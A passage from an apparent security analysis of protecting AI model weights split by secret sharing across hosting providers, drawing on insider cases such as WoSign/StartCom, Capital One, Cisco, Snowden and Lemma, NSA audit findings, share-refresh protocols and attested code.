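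While they denied the connection, the two companies voted separately in the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making body, which allows affiliated companies only one vote. Both voted on seven ballots after the sale, and they were the two endorsers of one of these. None of the votes was decisive, but one company controlled both sides of a check that relied on two separate companies. A model split between two hosts would have a similar weakness if one hidden operator ran both.

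Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced the penalty on 24 October, almost a year after the sale. By then WoSign agreed that it should have announced the purchase earlier, according to a summary on Mozilla's policy forum (2016). It was still unclear who controlled StartCom, and Sleevi (2016), in *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents*, asked whether to treat it as independent, as part of WoSign, or as part of Qihoo. An earlier investigation also linked several of the VPN providers to Qihoo, a Chinese security company.

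A developer could look for similar traces across hosts. Two brands might announce maintenance at the same hours, send monitoring data to the same address or deliver servers with the same unusual settings. One match would mean little, since Voltage Park and Gcore would share settings with Nebius for innocent reasons. The developer would also have fewer traces to work with than Mozilla had, because GPU clouds don't leave a public archive of everything they issue, as certificate authorities do.

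### Contracts that name sites and bar subletting

A frontier developer is a large customer, so it doesn't have to accept a host's standard terms. Its contract can require each host to name the building, give notice of any change of ownership and allow inspections, and can forbid subletting and resale. An honest reseller could not accept these terms, so they would rule out A and B in the example above. The market may be moving in the developer's favour, since Cipher now agrees design specifications with tenants before they sign.

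These contracts wouldn't rule out a shared landlord, because each one binds a single host. Host A breaks no promise if its landlord also rents to host B. A ban on subletting also may not cover a host that keeps its own servers but hires another company to administer them. The lease doesn't change, yet that company gets wider access than anyone else in the chain.

Naming a site fixes its address, but the people who own or run it can change after a sale or a new service contract. The developer would depend on the host to report the change. Mozilla had a rule requiring such reports, and the companies denied the sale even after Mozilla pointed out the rule. A host may also give a wrong answer in good faith if its own supplier is a reseller.

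A more useful clause would require each host to list every company and person with physical or administrative access, including its suppliers' staff, so that the developer could compare the lists. Some financial regulators require similar registers of suppliers. Hosts may resist because their agreements with landlords and operators are often confidential.

If the developer discovers one operator under two hosts, it has to move one host's share to another operator and then refresh the shares. If it refreshed them before the move, the same operator would receive both new shares. Ending a contract isn't enough, because that doesn't recover a share that somebody has already copied.

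## Staff who move from one provider to another

Cancelling a departing engineer's badge and passwords doesn't recover anything she has already copied. If she then joins another host of the same model, she may end up with both shares without working for both companies at once.

### What an engineer can take with her

Suppose an engineer leaves host A for host B. Her general skill makes her more capable of stealing from either host, but any other competent engineer has similar skill, and it doesn't create a link between A and B.

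She also takes her knowledge of A's systems, such as where A keeps its disk keys, how long it stores backups and how its staff confirm a work order. None of this contains any part of A's share, but it gives anyone she advises a better chance of reaching it. She could tell a thief what a believable work order looks like, or which former colleague might be open to an approach. Her own entry for A in the access table still changes to "no" on the day her access ends. Her knowledge becomes less useful as A changes its systems and staff.

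Access that A forgot to revoke is much more serious, because it lets her reach A's share directly. It could be a badge, a login or a digital key that lets a program into A's servers. While it works, she poses the same risk as the shared engineer in the earlier calculation, and a state that recruits her a year after the move can still get both shares.

Copying provider A's share is just as direct, but an employee who moves to provider B has to make the copy before her access to A ends. A state that recruits her only after the move gets B's share and whatever she remembers about A. If she did make a copy, A can't stop her from using it by revoking her access, and its logs won't record when she combines the two shares.

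### Paige Thompson and Amazon's customers

Paige Thompson had been a systems engineer on S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. According to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court opinion, she began breaking into the accounts of Amazon's cloud customers more than two years after she left. She scanned millions of public internet addresses for weaknesses, obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. The data from one of them, the bank Capital One, included personal information on 98 million Americans.

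She did not get in through her old job at Amazon. The Ninth Circuit does not describe any access she kept after leaving Amazon, and *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, attributes the thefts to a tool she built to find misconfigured accounts. CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no 'significant issues' at other companies allegedly breached* quotes an August 2019 letter in which Amazon's cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said that she got into Capital One through a misconfigured firewall.

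US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame. They asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon's failure to protect its services against this kind of attack was an unfair business practice (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). Their letter said that Google and Microsoft had addressed the flaw and that security experts had discussed it publicly for five years, according to American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach*. Inside knowledge therefore seems to have been unnecessary. Working on S3 presumably made Thompson more fluent with Amazon's storage, but an outsider with the same skill could probably have carried out the attack.

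So the case is poor evidence for the danger of former staff, and better evidence of a common cause that a table of who has access would miss. The victims used the same cloud and had left similar openings, so one attacker could breach them even if they had no employee in common. Two hosts that made the same mistake in setting up their servers could likewise lose both shares to one person who had never worked for either.

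Capital One also learned of the theft from someone outside the bank, a security professional to whom Thompson had sent links to the data. A thief who told no one might have gone undetected for much longer.

### Sudhish Ramesh and Cisco's servers

Sudhish Ramesh got far more help from his former job at Cisco, a networking company, where he worked from August 2016 to April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, he belonged to a platform team and had access to the servers that ran Webex Teams, Cisco's video-meeting and messaging application. Cisco rented those servers from Amazon. After resigning, he joined Stitch Fix, a personal styling service (Levitsky, 2020).

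On 24 September 2018, about five months after he left Cisco, Ramesh entered its cloud systems without permission and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines. This shut down more than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers, according to *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

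The prosecutors don't explain how he still had access. ITPro says he used "his AWS key", which suggests that Cisco had left one of his credentials active, though he might have kept a key that belonged to the team. He probably also knew from his job which machines mattered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack* notes that the court documents give no reason for what he did.

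He launched the code from his own account on Google's cloud, so he didn't need a badge or have to visit a building. Amazon had no obvious way to know that one of Cisco's engineers had resigned, just as a colocation operator can't tell when a tenant's employee leaves. If host A rents its servers from a larger cloud, A has to cancel a departing employee's key itself.

Ramesh destroyed machines and, according to the prosecutors, compromised no customer data. Permission to delete a machine doesn't always include permission to read what is on it, so the case doesn't prove that he could have copied a share. It does show that a former employee can do serious damage months after leaving. Stitch Fix wasn't another host for Cisco's data either, so neither Ramesh nor Thompson collected two parts of one secret by changing jobs.

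Deterrence matters more once an employer can no longer supervise someone. Ramesh got two years in prison. Thompson got about 100 days, which she had already served, and five years of probation, although the sentencing guidelines recommended 14 years or more. The appeals court threw out her sentence, partly because the trial judge had given too little weight to deterring others. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, the same judge again declined to send her back to prison, but kept an order to pay $40.7 million in restitution. Few people would want to owe that much, but someone whom a foreign state has promised to pay and relocate may not be very worried by either punishment.

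### How often people move

A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint says that employees of AI companies "frequently job-hop" and mentions lawsuits over files that staff allegedly took to new employers. It doesn't say how often staff move, and it is more about the companies that build models than the cloud providers that host them. Court cases can't show how often staff keep their access after leaving, because they include only the people who used that access and got caught.

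As an invented example, suppose a model is split between two hosts, each with 100 people who can access its share. Each year, 15 of them leave each host, and one in ten of those leavers goes to the other host, which makes three movers a year. If the shares never change, then after five years 15 people will have had access to both, even if no one worked at both hosts at the same time.

If the hosts fail to cancel access for one in ten staff who move between them, someone will keep leftover access about once every three years. Under Equinix's rule, an unused badge could then work for up to a year, and a digital key might work for longer. On these numbers, far more people have had the chance to take a copy with them than to get back in after moving, but leftover access is worse because a state can recruit the person after the move.

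A developer could replace these guesses by asking each host for the start and end dates of everyone with access to its share. The developer should count only these people, because a host with 5,000 staff and high turnover in sales may have very little turnover among its machine room staff.

### Refreshing the shares

Developers often serve the same weights for months. If the shares also stay the same, a share copied at provider A in January can still be combined with one copied at provider B in June. Share refresh prevents this by re-randomising the shares without changing the model.

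In the earlier example, host A holds 80 and host B holds 58, which add up to a weight of 37 modulo 101. To refresh the shares, A adds 25 to its share and B subtracts 25. A now holds 105, which is 4 modulo 101, and B holds 33. The new shares still add up to 37. But if an engineer copied the old 80 from A and later finds the 33 at B, adding them gives her 113, which is 12 modulo 101. That is 25 less than the real weight, and if she doesn't know the number 25, every possible weight remains equally likely.

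The hosts need a new random number for every weight, and neither should choose it alone. If A contributes 7 and B contributes 18, someone who predicted A's number would still not know the total.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives the standard version for threshold sharing. Each server picks a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0 and sends every other server its value at that server's point. Each server then adds the values it receives to its own share. In the earlier example, three hosts held the points 57, 77 and 97 on the line 37 + 20x. If their contributions add up to 30x, the new line is 37 + 50x and the new shares are 87, 36 and 86. Any two of the new shares still give 37, but the first host's old 57 and the second host's new 36 give 2 × 57 − 36 = 78.

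No dealer takes part, so nobody has to handle the complete model. *Pivot* (2026) uses the same idea in a protocol for splitting a cryptographic key between servers, and notes that one honest contribution is enough to re-randomise the shares. A developer could also split a new version of its model with new random numbers, which would make the old shares useless against that version. But its staff would have to handle every share again, and the old version would remain exposed.

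Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. With a weekly refresh, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough servers.

### The cost for a large model

Researchers mostly designed these protocols for small secrets such as keys, and a model is much bigger. The trillion-weight model used earlier has shares of 8 terabytes each. In the basic protocol every host sends every other host one number per weight, so each pair of hosts exchanges 8 terabytes in each direction, and three hosts send 48 terabytes in total. Sending 8 terabytes takes a little over five minutes at 200 gigabits per second, the speed of the link Liu and colleagues used, and nearly two hours at 10 gigabits per second.

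Each host also has to read and rewrite its share. At 400 terabytes a day, reading an 8-terabyte share would take about half an hour, and the whole job perhaps an hour or two. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) use that speed in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, where they warn that renewing shares could become impractical for large archives. They estimate that just reading the 80 petabytes in one archive would take 6.75 months, and that writing everything back would at least double the time.

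Checking that every host contributed honestly takes the most computation. The checks in Herzberg and colleagues' protocol need at least one exponentiation (raising a number to a very large power) per weight. Assuming a processor core does 100,000 exponentiations a second, a trillion would take nearly four months on one core, or about three hours on a thousand. A developer worried mainly about people copying shares might skip these checks, which don't detect copying.

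Subbiah and Blough (2005), in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, proposed a method that takes much less work. The servers generate new shares of a single hidden value, and each server adds its share of that value to everything it stores. Using this for individual weights would be a mistake, because each server would change all its shares by the same number. Suppose a second weight is 40, split into 20 at A and 20 at B, and the hosts again use 25 for both weights. B's new shares are 33 and 96. Combined with A's old shares, they give 12 and 15 instead of 37 and 40. Both results are off by 25, so a thief who can guess one weight can work out the rest of the model. Treating the entire model as one secret would avoid the problem, but the hidden value would then have to be as large as the model, so the method would no longer save work.

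A safer shortcut is for the hosts to agree on a short random seed and expand it into a separate number for each weight, so that they send almost nothing over the network. But the protection then depends on the program that expands the seed, and anyone who obtains the seed can reverse the refresh.

With any of these methods, the hosts must switch to the new shares together, because a calculation that mixed old and new shares would produce nonsense. Based on these estimates, a monthly refresh seems to add little to the cost of serving a large model, and a weekly one seems feasible.

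### What refresh can't prevent

Refresh works only if the hosts erase the old shares. Suppose an engineer copies 58 at B in January and joins A in June, after several refreshes. If A still has its January backup, she can find the 80 there and recover the weight. She could also recover it if she found the 80 on a failed disk in a repair firm's storeroom. Keeping the random numbers used in a refresh is equally dangerous. If the hosts have refreshed only once and A has kept the 25, she can subtract it from her copied 58 to get B's current share of 33. *Pivot* therefore has its servers erase the temporary refresh data along with the old shares.

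Neither host can easily verify that the other has erased anything. But with two additive shares, either host can protect an old pair by carefully deleting its own share, provided that nobody copied that share first.

The hosts also need to replace the keys that protect messages between them. Herzberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who learns a server's private key can impersonate that server for as long as the key lasts, so their protocol renews these keys in every period. Otherwise, an engineer who left with one of A's keys could still impersonate A long after her copy of the share had expired.

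Their full protocol also doesn't suit the simplest way of splitting a model, which is between two hosts. It requires the attacker to control fewer than half of the servers in any period, so that enough honest ones remain to recover the secret, and one compromised host out of two is already half. Refresh between two hosts can still defeat someone who only copies shares, but a host that deliberately sends bad numbers could ruin the shares. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses refresh with a dishonest majority.

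Someone who can reach both shares in the same period still gets the model, and that can include a person who changes jobs quickly. If the hosts refresh every four weeks and an engineer takes two weeks off between jobs, there is an even chance that no refresh falls in the gap. In that case, she could copy A's share on her last day and find the matching share on her first day at B. A weekly refresh would always fall within those two weeks, but it could miss someone who left A on Tuesday and started at B on Wednesday. Herzberg and colleagues also count a server that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in the periods before and after it, because the old and new shares both pass through the server.

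Hosts should therefore schedule refreshes around staff moves as well as at regular intervals. B could withhold access from every new employee until the next refresh, which would make any share she had copied at a previous host useless. With 15 new employees a year at each of the two hosts, even a separate refresh for each one would mean only about 30 a year. This doesn't help if someone who moved from A can still log in there, because she could then copy A's new share as well.

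## Contractor administrators in compartmented intelligence systems

Refreshing the shares doesn't stop an administrator who can log in to several hosts in the same week. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem because they divide their secrets between separate groups of staff, then hire contractors to run the computers that hold all the secrets.

### Compartments and the people who maintain them

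A US security clearance means the government trusts someone with secrets up to a certain level, such as Top Secret. To read particular information at that level, the person also needs a reason to see it, known as a need to know. For the most sensitive material, agencies set up compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. An analyst who works on one country's missiles may be unable to open a report on another country's submarines, even though both subjects are Top Secret. If the analyst turns out to be a spy, the submarine reports should still be safe.

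Administrators don't fit well into a compartmented system, because they create accounts, set permissions, make backups and move files for every compartment on the machines they look after. An agency could give each compartment its own administrators, but it would need many more of them. The list of approved readers is a setting on a computer, so an administrator who isn't on it can often get around it. Encryption can prevent this if the administrator can't reach the keys.

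Suppose ten compartments have 100 readers each, with no overlap, and one team of 20 administrators maintains them all. At the recruitment rate used earlier (1 in 10,000 per person per year), a foreign intelligence service has about a 1 percent chance each year of getting into any given compartment through its readers, and a 0.2 percent chance of recruiting an administrator. The administrators account for about a sixth of the expected compartment losses, but nearly all the risk of losing all ten in the same year.

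An agency worries about every compartment, because each holds secrets worth stealing on their own. If a developer has split its weights additively, a thief needs every share to learn anything about them. An administrator who can access everything therefore accounts for even more of the developer's risk than of the agency's.

### Edward Snowden at Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes in detail how he took them. Snowden, a former CIA technician, joined the contractor Perot Systems in 2009. Dell bought the company that year and, at the end of March 2012, moved him to Hawaii to administer systems for the NSA.

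Part of his work there was moving large numbers of files between internal servers. On 12 July 2012 he began copying documents in bulk from the NSA's internal network and from a Top Secret network that all the US intelligence agencies use. The shared network let an administrator at one agency's site collect material from the others.

The committee describes three ways he got past the limits on his access, none of which took advanced computer skills. He used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives. He asked several colleagues for their credentials to reach information his own account couldn't open, and one of them later lost his clearance and resigned. He also exploited a weakness in how the NSA had set up its workstations, and the committee found no evidence that the agency knew about it.

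Snowden's copying resembled his normal work, so its volume didn't set off any alerts. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was much fuller than most people's and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation consistent with his job. A host's administrators might also copy a whole share for legitimate reasons, such as a backup or a move to a new server, so an alarm based on volume could miss a thief among them.

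In late March 2013, Snowden left Dell for Booz Allen Hamilton, another NSA contractor, to work as an analyst. The new job gave him access to more documents, but he couldn't take them out from his new desk. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he went back after hours to his old desk, in a different NSA building a 20-minute drive away, where his new job gave him no reason to be. An access table built from the contractors' staff lists would have recorded his departure from Dell in March, but not that he could still use his old desk.

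Nobody caught him in the roughly ten months this went on. In May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, after his leave had ended, and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first article appeared. Four days later he identified himself as the source.

Official documents generally say Snowden took 1.5 million documents, but this number is uncertain. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) calls it an estimate, and the committee's review says "more than" 1.5 million in some places and "nearly" 1.5 million in another. The figure excludes another 374,000 documents he took from an Army system, which turned out to be blank. By August 2016, the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1% of the total, which would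 be fewer than 1,500 documents. Snowden says he never shared the full collection with anyone.

The rest of the committee's account also needs some caution. Its staff did not interview Snowden, and they learned what his co-workers had said from officials who had read reports of the interviews. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) says that he and other critics vehemently deny the committee's conclusions, including the claim that workplace quarrels mattered more to him than his conscience. The story about borrowed credentials is more relevant here than his motive because it bears on which systems he could reach. It comes from the NSA's own briefings to the committee, so it is less certain than his job history.

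### Abraham Lemma's work for three agencies

Abraham Lemma seems closer to the engineer who works for two hosts at once. On 3 November 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). He had been an IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The 2023 announcements of the charges didn't name the company that employed him.

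WUSA9's *Maryland man charged with espionage* reports that he had worked nights at the State Department since 2021 and also had a day job at the Justice Department. He started the day job, as a contract management analyst, in about May 2022, according to FedScoop's *Department of State IT contractor arrested on espionage charges*.

The two jobs overlapped for more than a year, but the second may have contributed nothing to the theft. According to the 2023 charges, he removed material from the State Department, where he worked in the intelligence bureau. FedScoop reports that he allegedly searched classified portals there for other agencies' reports without a need to know their contents. The portals had already brought the agencies' reports together, so one account at one department was enough to reach them. Three hosts could create the same weakness by sending their backups to one storage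 service.

It isn't clear how much of his access came from being an administrator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested on Espionage Charges* called him a help desk technician, while the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *Maryland Man Working for the Government Charged with Espionage* called him an IT administrator. According to Mereja Media's *Former US contractor admits passing secrets to Ethiopian officials during Ethiopia's war*, prosecutors now say he used his administrator access to remove electronic files and also carried handwritten notes out. He may have needed only an ordinary user's rights to search a portal, in which case the compartments failed because the portal let too many people look.

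Investigators alleged that between December 2022 and August 2023 the contractor copied information from at least 85 intelligence reports, most of them about Ethiopia, and printed or downloaded material from at least 48 more, according to court documents quoted in CNN's *Federal contractor charged with sending classified US information to Ethiopia* (2023). The FBI says Ethiopian officials used what he sent in military operations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. contractor admits passing U.S. top-secret information to Ethiopia in its war* (2026) reports that he agreed to a sentence of from 10 years to 21 years and 10 months, which the court still has to accept, and that a judge will sentence him in April 2027.

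He may also have shared his access. According to an FBI affidavit described by Mereja Media, someone at an Ethiopian internet address accessed a government system linked to his work 31 times in ten weeks of 2023, sometimes when he wasn't in Ethiopia. CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage* reports the allegation that he likely let his foreign contacts use his account.

After the arrest of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member accused of leaking secrets, the State Department chose to spend 60 days reviewing the security of its own Top Secret network, and found signs that a contractor had been removing information. The original complaint covered less than eight months of copying, but the plea covers a conspiracy that began in 2021, so he had been passing on secrets for well over a year before the period in the complaint.

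### The NSA's reforms and the 2016 audit

After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, to limit what insiders could do. Its director wanted them finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress then asked for an independent check. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven of the 40, all concerning administrators and other users with more rights than ordinary work requires.

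| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| A new model with tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove rights they don't need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
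| Fewer privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Fewer people authorised to transfer data on removable media | Not done, and the number rose |

The auditors chose these seven measures because they thought them the most important for security, so the results may not be typical of the other 33. The results also may not be typical of the whole agency, because the auditors visited four sites that they didn't pick at random.

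The findings on data centres are the most relevant to hosts. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter its data centres, but had no guidance on managing keys. At three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors saw unlocked server racks. Requiring two people to enter a room together achieves less if the racks inside are open, because a pair who came to repair one server can reach all the others. The NSA was a tenant at the North Carolina site, a university laboratory, and hosts are often tenants too.

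The NSA also struggled to reduce the number of privileged users, partly because it had never known how many there were. Before the leak, it listed them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Its list of people allowed to transfer data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In the summer of 2013, the NSA removed some users' privileged access and made them apply to get it back. It reported this as a reduction, though it could not document the starting number. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

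If a developer asks its hosts to cut the number of people who can reach a share, each host could truthfully report that it had removed some accounts and still end the year with more administrators than it started with. The developer would need dated lists of names to know whether the number had gone down.

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but thought the report too harsh. It said that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have planned how to measure its progress. Without such a plan, the NSA had declared some measures complete when it had only partly carried them out. Unless somebody visits the host and checks its measures, for example by testing whether the rack doors are locked, a developer should expect the host's annual security statement to contain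 the same error.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, a few simple changes could have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took, including requiring two people for any transfer to removable media. The committee made this judgement in hindsight, when investigators already knew his method. But it also reports that many of the reforms, some of them fairly simple, were still unfinished in July 2014, more than a year after the leak, and that four were still unfinished in August 2016. The NSA needed years to bring its administrators under control, even with a large budget and a recent disaster to learn from, so a contract clause probably won't get a small GPU cloud to do it in a few months.

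### How far the comparison applies to separate hosts

Both men had passed much stricter vetting than most commercial technicians face. Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and took two polygraph tests before the Hawaii job. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

Snowden's vetting was also worse than it looked. In 2011 an outside company reinvestigated him without speaking to his former supervisors at the CIA, and it relied on his mother and girlfriend as character references. The CIA had put a warning about him in the database that agencies use to check clearances, but the NSA never saw it because it had looked him up about three weeks before the warning was added. The CIA refused to accept him when Dell tried to place him there in 2010 because of the warning, but about 18 months later he was administering systems for the NSA as a Dell contractor.

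Commercial hosts don't have a common database of this kind, and a company that sends an engineer away has little reason to tell a rival why. A maintenance firm could therefore send host B an engineer whom host A had rejected, and B might never find out. Separate companies are probably worse than separate agencies at catching this.

In other ways the two cases make hosts look less safe than they are. The agencies belong to one government and had deliberately connected their systems. The NSA mentioned in its reply to the auditors a change of policy from "need to know" to "need to share", and a new computing environment for all the intelligence agencies. The House Intelligence Committee expected that environment to be more secure overall but to increase some risks. Competing hosts have no such policy, and an administrator at A has no account at B unless somebody gives her one. Snowden and Lemma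 reached other agencies' documents through these shared systems, so neither case shows that a single administrator can get into organisations that keep their systems apart.

Both men could also do serious harm with a small part of what their agencies held. Lemma could carry out useful secrets as handwritten notes. A thief of secret-shared weights needs essentially all of every share, which for a model with a trillion weights means 8 terabytes from each host, far too much to copy by hand. That should make the theft easier to notice than Lemma's, provided the host checks large transfers even when an administrator has a plausible reason for them.

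The audit's public version leaves out the number of privileged users, so we can't tell from these cases how often administrators turn against their employers. But we can compare the value of good vetting with the value of separate staff. Suppose a model is split additively between two hosts with 20 administrators each, and any administrator can copy the share at a host where they work. The table shows the yearly chance of losing both shares when the hosts have no administrators in common and when a contractor supplies five who work at both.

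| Yearly chance of recruiting one administrator | No shared administrators | Five shared administrators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 200 |

Two hosts that share no administrators are slightly safer than two well-vetted hosts that share five, even if the first pair's administrators are ten times easier to recruit. This comparison uses invented recruitment rates, but if commercial vetting is weaker than the government's by a factor of ten or less, a developer gains more from keeping out the five shared contractors than from giving everyone a security clearance.

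## The model owner's staff, who hold every share

A developer's own employees could steal the model even if the developer kept out every contractor its hosts have in common. As the dealer, the developer has the complete model before the split and usually afterwards too. The deployment engineer in the access table works for the developer, probably alongside many other people who can read the weights without access to any host.

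### Where the weights are whole

A training cluster holds all the weights in memory, because training changes every one of them at each step. The cluster also regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy that lets the owner resume training after a crash. The table below shows where the weights go next, based on judgements about how developers usually work.

| Stage | Where the complete weights are | Owner's staff who could take them |
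|---|---|---|
| Training | Memory of the training cluster | Cluster administrators, and researchers who run code there |
| Checkpoints | Storage attached to the cluster | The same people and storage administrators |
| Backups | A second storage system | Anyone who can restore a backup |
| Testing and fine-tuning | Other clusters | The researchers who do this work |
| Splitting | The machine that makes the shares | Whoever runs that machine |
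| Serving | Nowhere, if the hosts compute on shares | Anyone who can log in to every host or change the code there |
| Update | All the places above, again | All the people above |

If the owner rents its training cluster, the cloud company's staff may also be able to read the complete weights. Splitting the finished model between three hosts does not prevent that earlier exposure.

The complete model is also easier to copy than the shares. At two bytes per weight, a common size, a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, while each share takes up 8. Stealing shares from three hosts therefore means copying 24 terabytes, twelve times as much as stealing the model from its owner. Copying the model over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours.

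Old checkpoints add to the problem. An owner that keeps one a day from a 90-day training run has 90 complete files, and the last dozen or so are probably almost as valuable as the final model.

During serving, no machine holds the whole model, but the owner's staff can reach all the shares in two ways. An engineer with deployment credentials for every host can log in and copy them. An engineer who writes the serving software may not need a login, because a code update could make each server send its share somewhere else. The hosts have little choice but to run the owner's code, since only the owner knows how its model works.

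### Access inside OpenAI

The best public evidence on staff access at a frontier developer is about code. Reuters published a story in 2026, carried by The Indian Express, after the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. In it, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

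OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. If this is right, read access to the shared repository would not count as a "yes" in the access table. It might still help a thief, who needs to know the model's layout to run a stolen copy. The story does not say how many people can read the weights or restore a backup.

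Anyone who takes over an employee's account also gets that employee's access to the code. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used a rival's AI model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

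Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and that employees often modified them without security testing. This is closer to the code-update route, because a careless or deliberate change to a tool that handles weights can leak them. OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly. According to The Indian Express, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

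The critics are mostly anonymous, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring investors before a share sale. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, made a more general complaint under his own name, that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, developers will resist any protection that slows training or releases.

### One administrator over several clouds

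Engineers who build systems on secret sharing have encountered the dealer problem before. Dauterman and colleagues describe an app that backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key between virtual machines on different clouds. No cloud company can read a key, but the developer administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials gets every user's key. Liu and colleagues likewise say that commercial systems in which one administrator controls all the servers "do not truly provide distributed trust".

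The developer can avoid this by giving up control and letting separate organisations run the servers on different clouds with different hardware. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed working systems and found that some developers had done this, though it took them considerable time. Because the organisations have no common release process, they have to debug and test their software across organisations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collects usage statistics through two servers, one run by Mozilla and the other by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit. ISRG and the US National Institutes of Health each ran one of the two servers for COVID-19 exposure statistics. Private DNS, which prevents any one company from learning both who is looking up a website and which site they want, also relies on separate companies to run its two halves.

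Companies that store cryptocurrency for customers split each signing key between several hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold keys. The modules sign transactions by multi-party computation, so none of them ever has the whole key. But a single company sets up and maintains all the modules that share a key. The customer can't check that the company split the key as promised, so the arrangement is secure only if the company was honest during setup. The company could lock itself out of the modules afterwards, but then it couldn't fix bugs.

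A model owner that gave up control would have each host's staff install the software and have no login of its own. Its engineers would have to diagnose faults in a very complicated system through three other companies, which would be painful for an owner that releases new software every week.

### Attested code and a public log

Dauterman and colleagues propose that a developer keep running the whole system but let others check what code it runs. Each server has an enclave that can attest to its code. To do this, the hardware signs a statement containing a hash, a short fingerprint of the program. The developer publishes the program so that anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the signed one.

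Updates need an extra step, because a malicious new program could fail to report itself. The enclave therefore permanently runs a small supervising program, which accepts new code only with the developer's signature. Before running new code, the supervisor sends out the code's hash and adds it to a log that nobody can edit. The code then runs in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with the supervisor. Every server keeps its own copy of the log, so one honest server is enough to reveal a false entry elsewhere. The servers should use different makes of enclave, since otherwise a single flaw could open all of them.

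In a prototype on Amazon's cloud, a server took 15.8 milliseconds to produce its part of a digital signature, 55 percent longer than the 10.2 milliseconds it took without the protection. Most of the increase came from the sandbox. This result is little help in estimating the slowdown for a language model, which would run on different chips and do far more work.

Dauterman and colleagues admit they can offer only "limited protection" against a developer who is the attacker and can still push updates. Such a developer could publish code with a backdoor that is very hard for reviewers to spot. For highly sensitive uses, they suggest the developer give up the ability to push updates.

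In their design, users check the developer. With model weights, the owner wants to check its own employees, so its security team or the hosts would have to read the log. The owner would also need to add a delay, because code that copies a share can finish running long before anybody reviews it. If every host waited 48 hours between the log entry and the first run, a reviewer would have two days to object. Even without a delay, the log would deter an engineer who expected someone to trace the code back to her, but it would not deter one who planned to leave the country before that happened.

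### The collapse of Multichain

Multichain ran a bridge that, like Ronin's, moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. It kept users' deposits in wallets controlled by multi-party computation. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer claimed that the user agreement promised that the servers, called nodes, were "incapable of one-person control".

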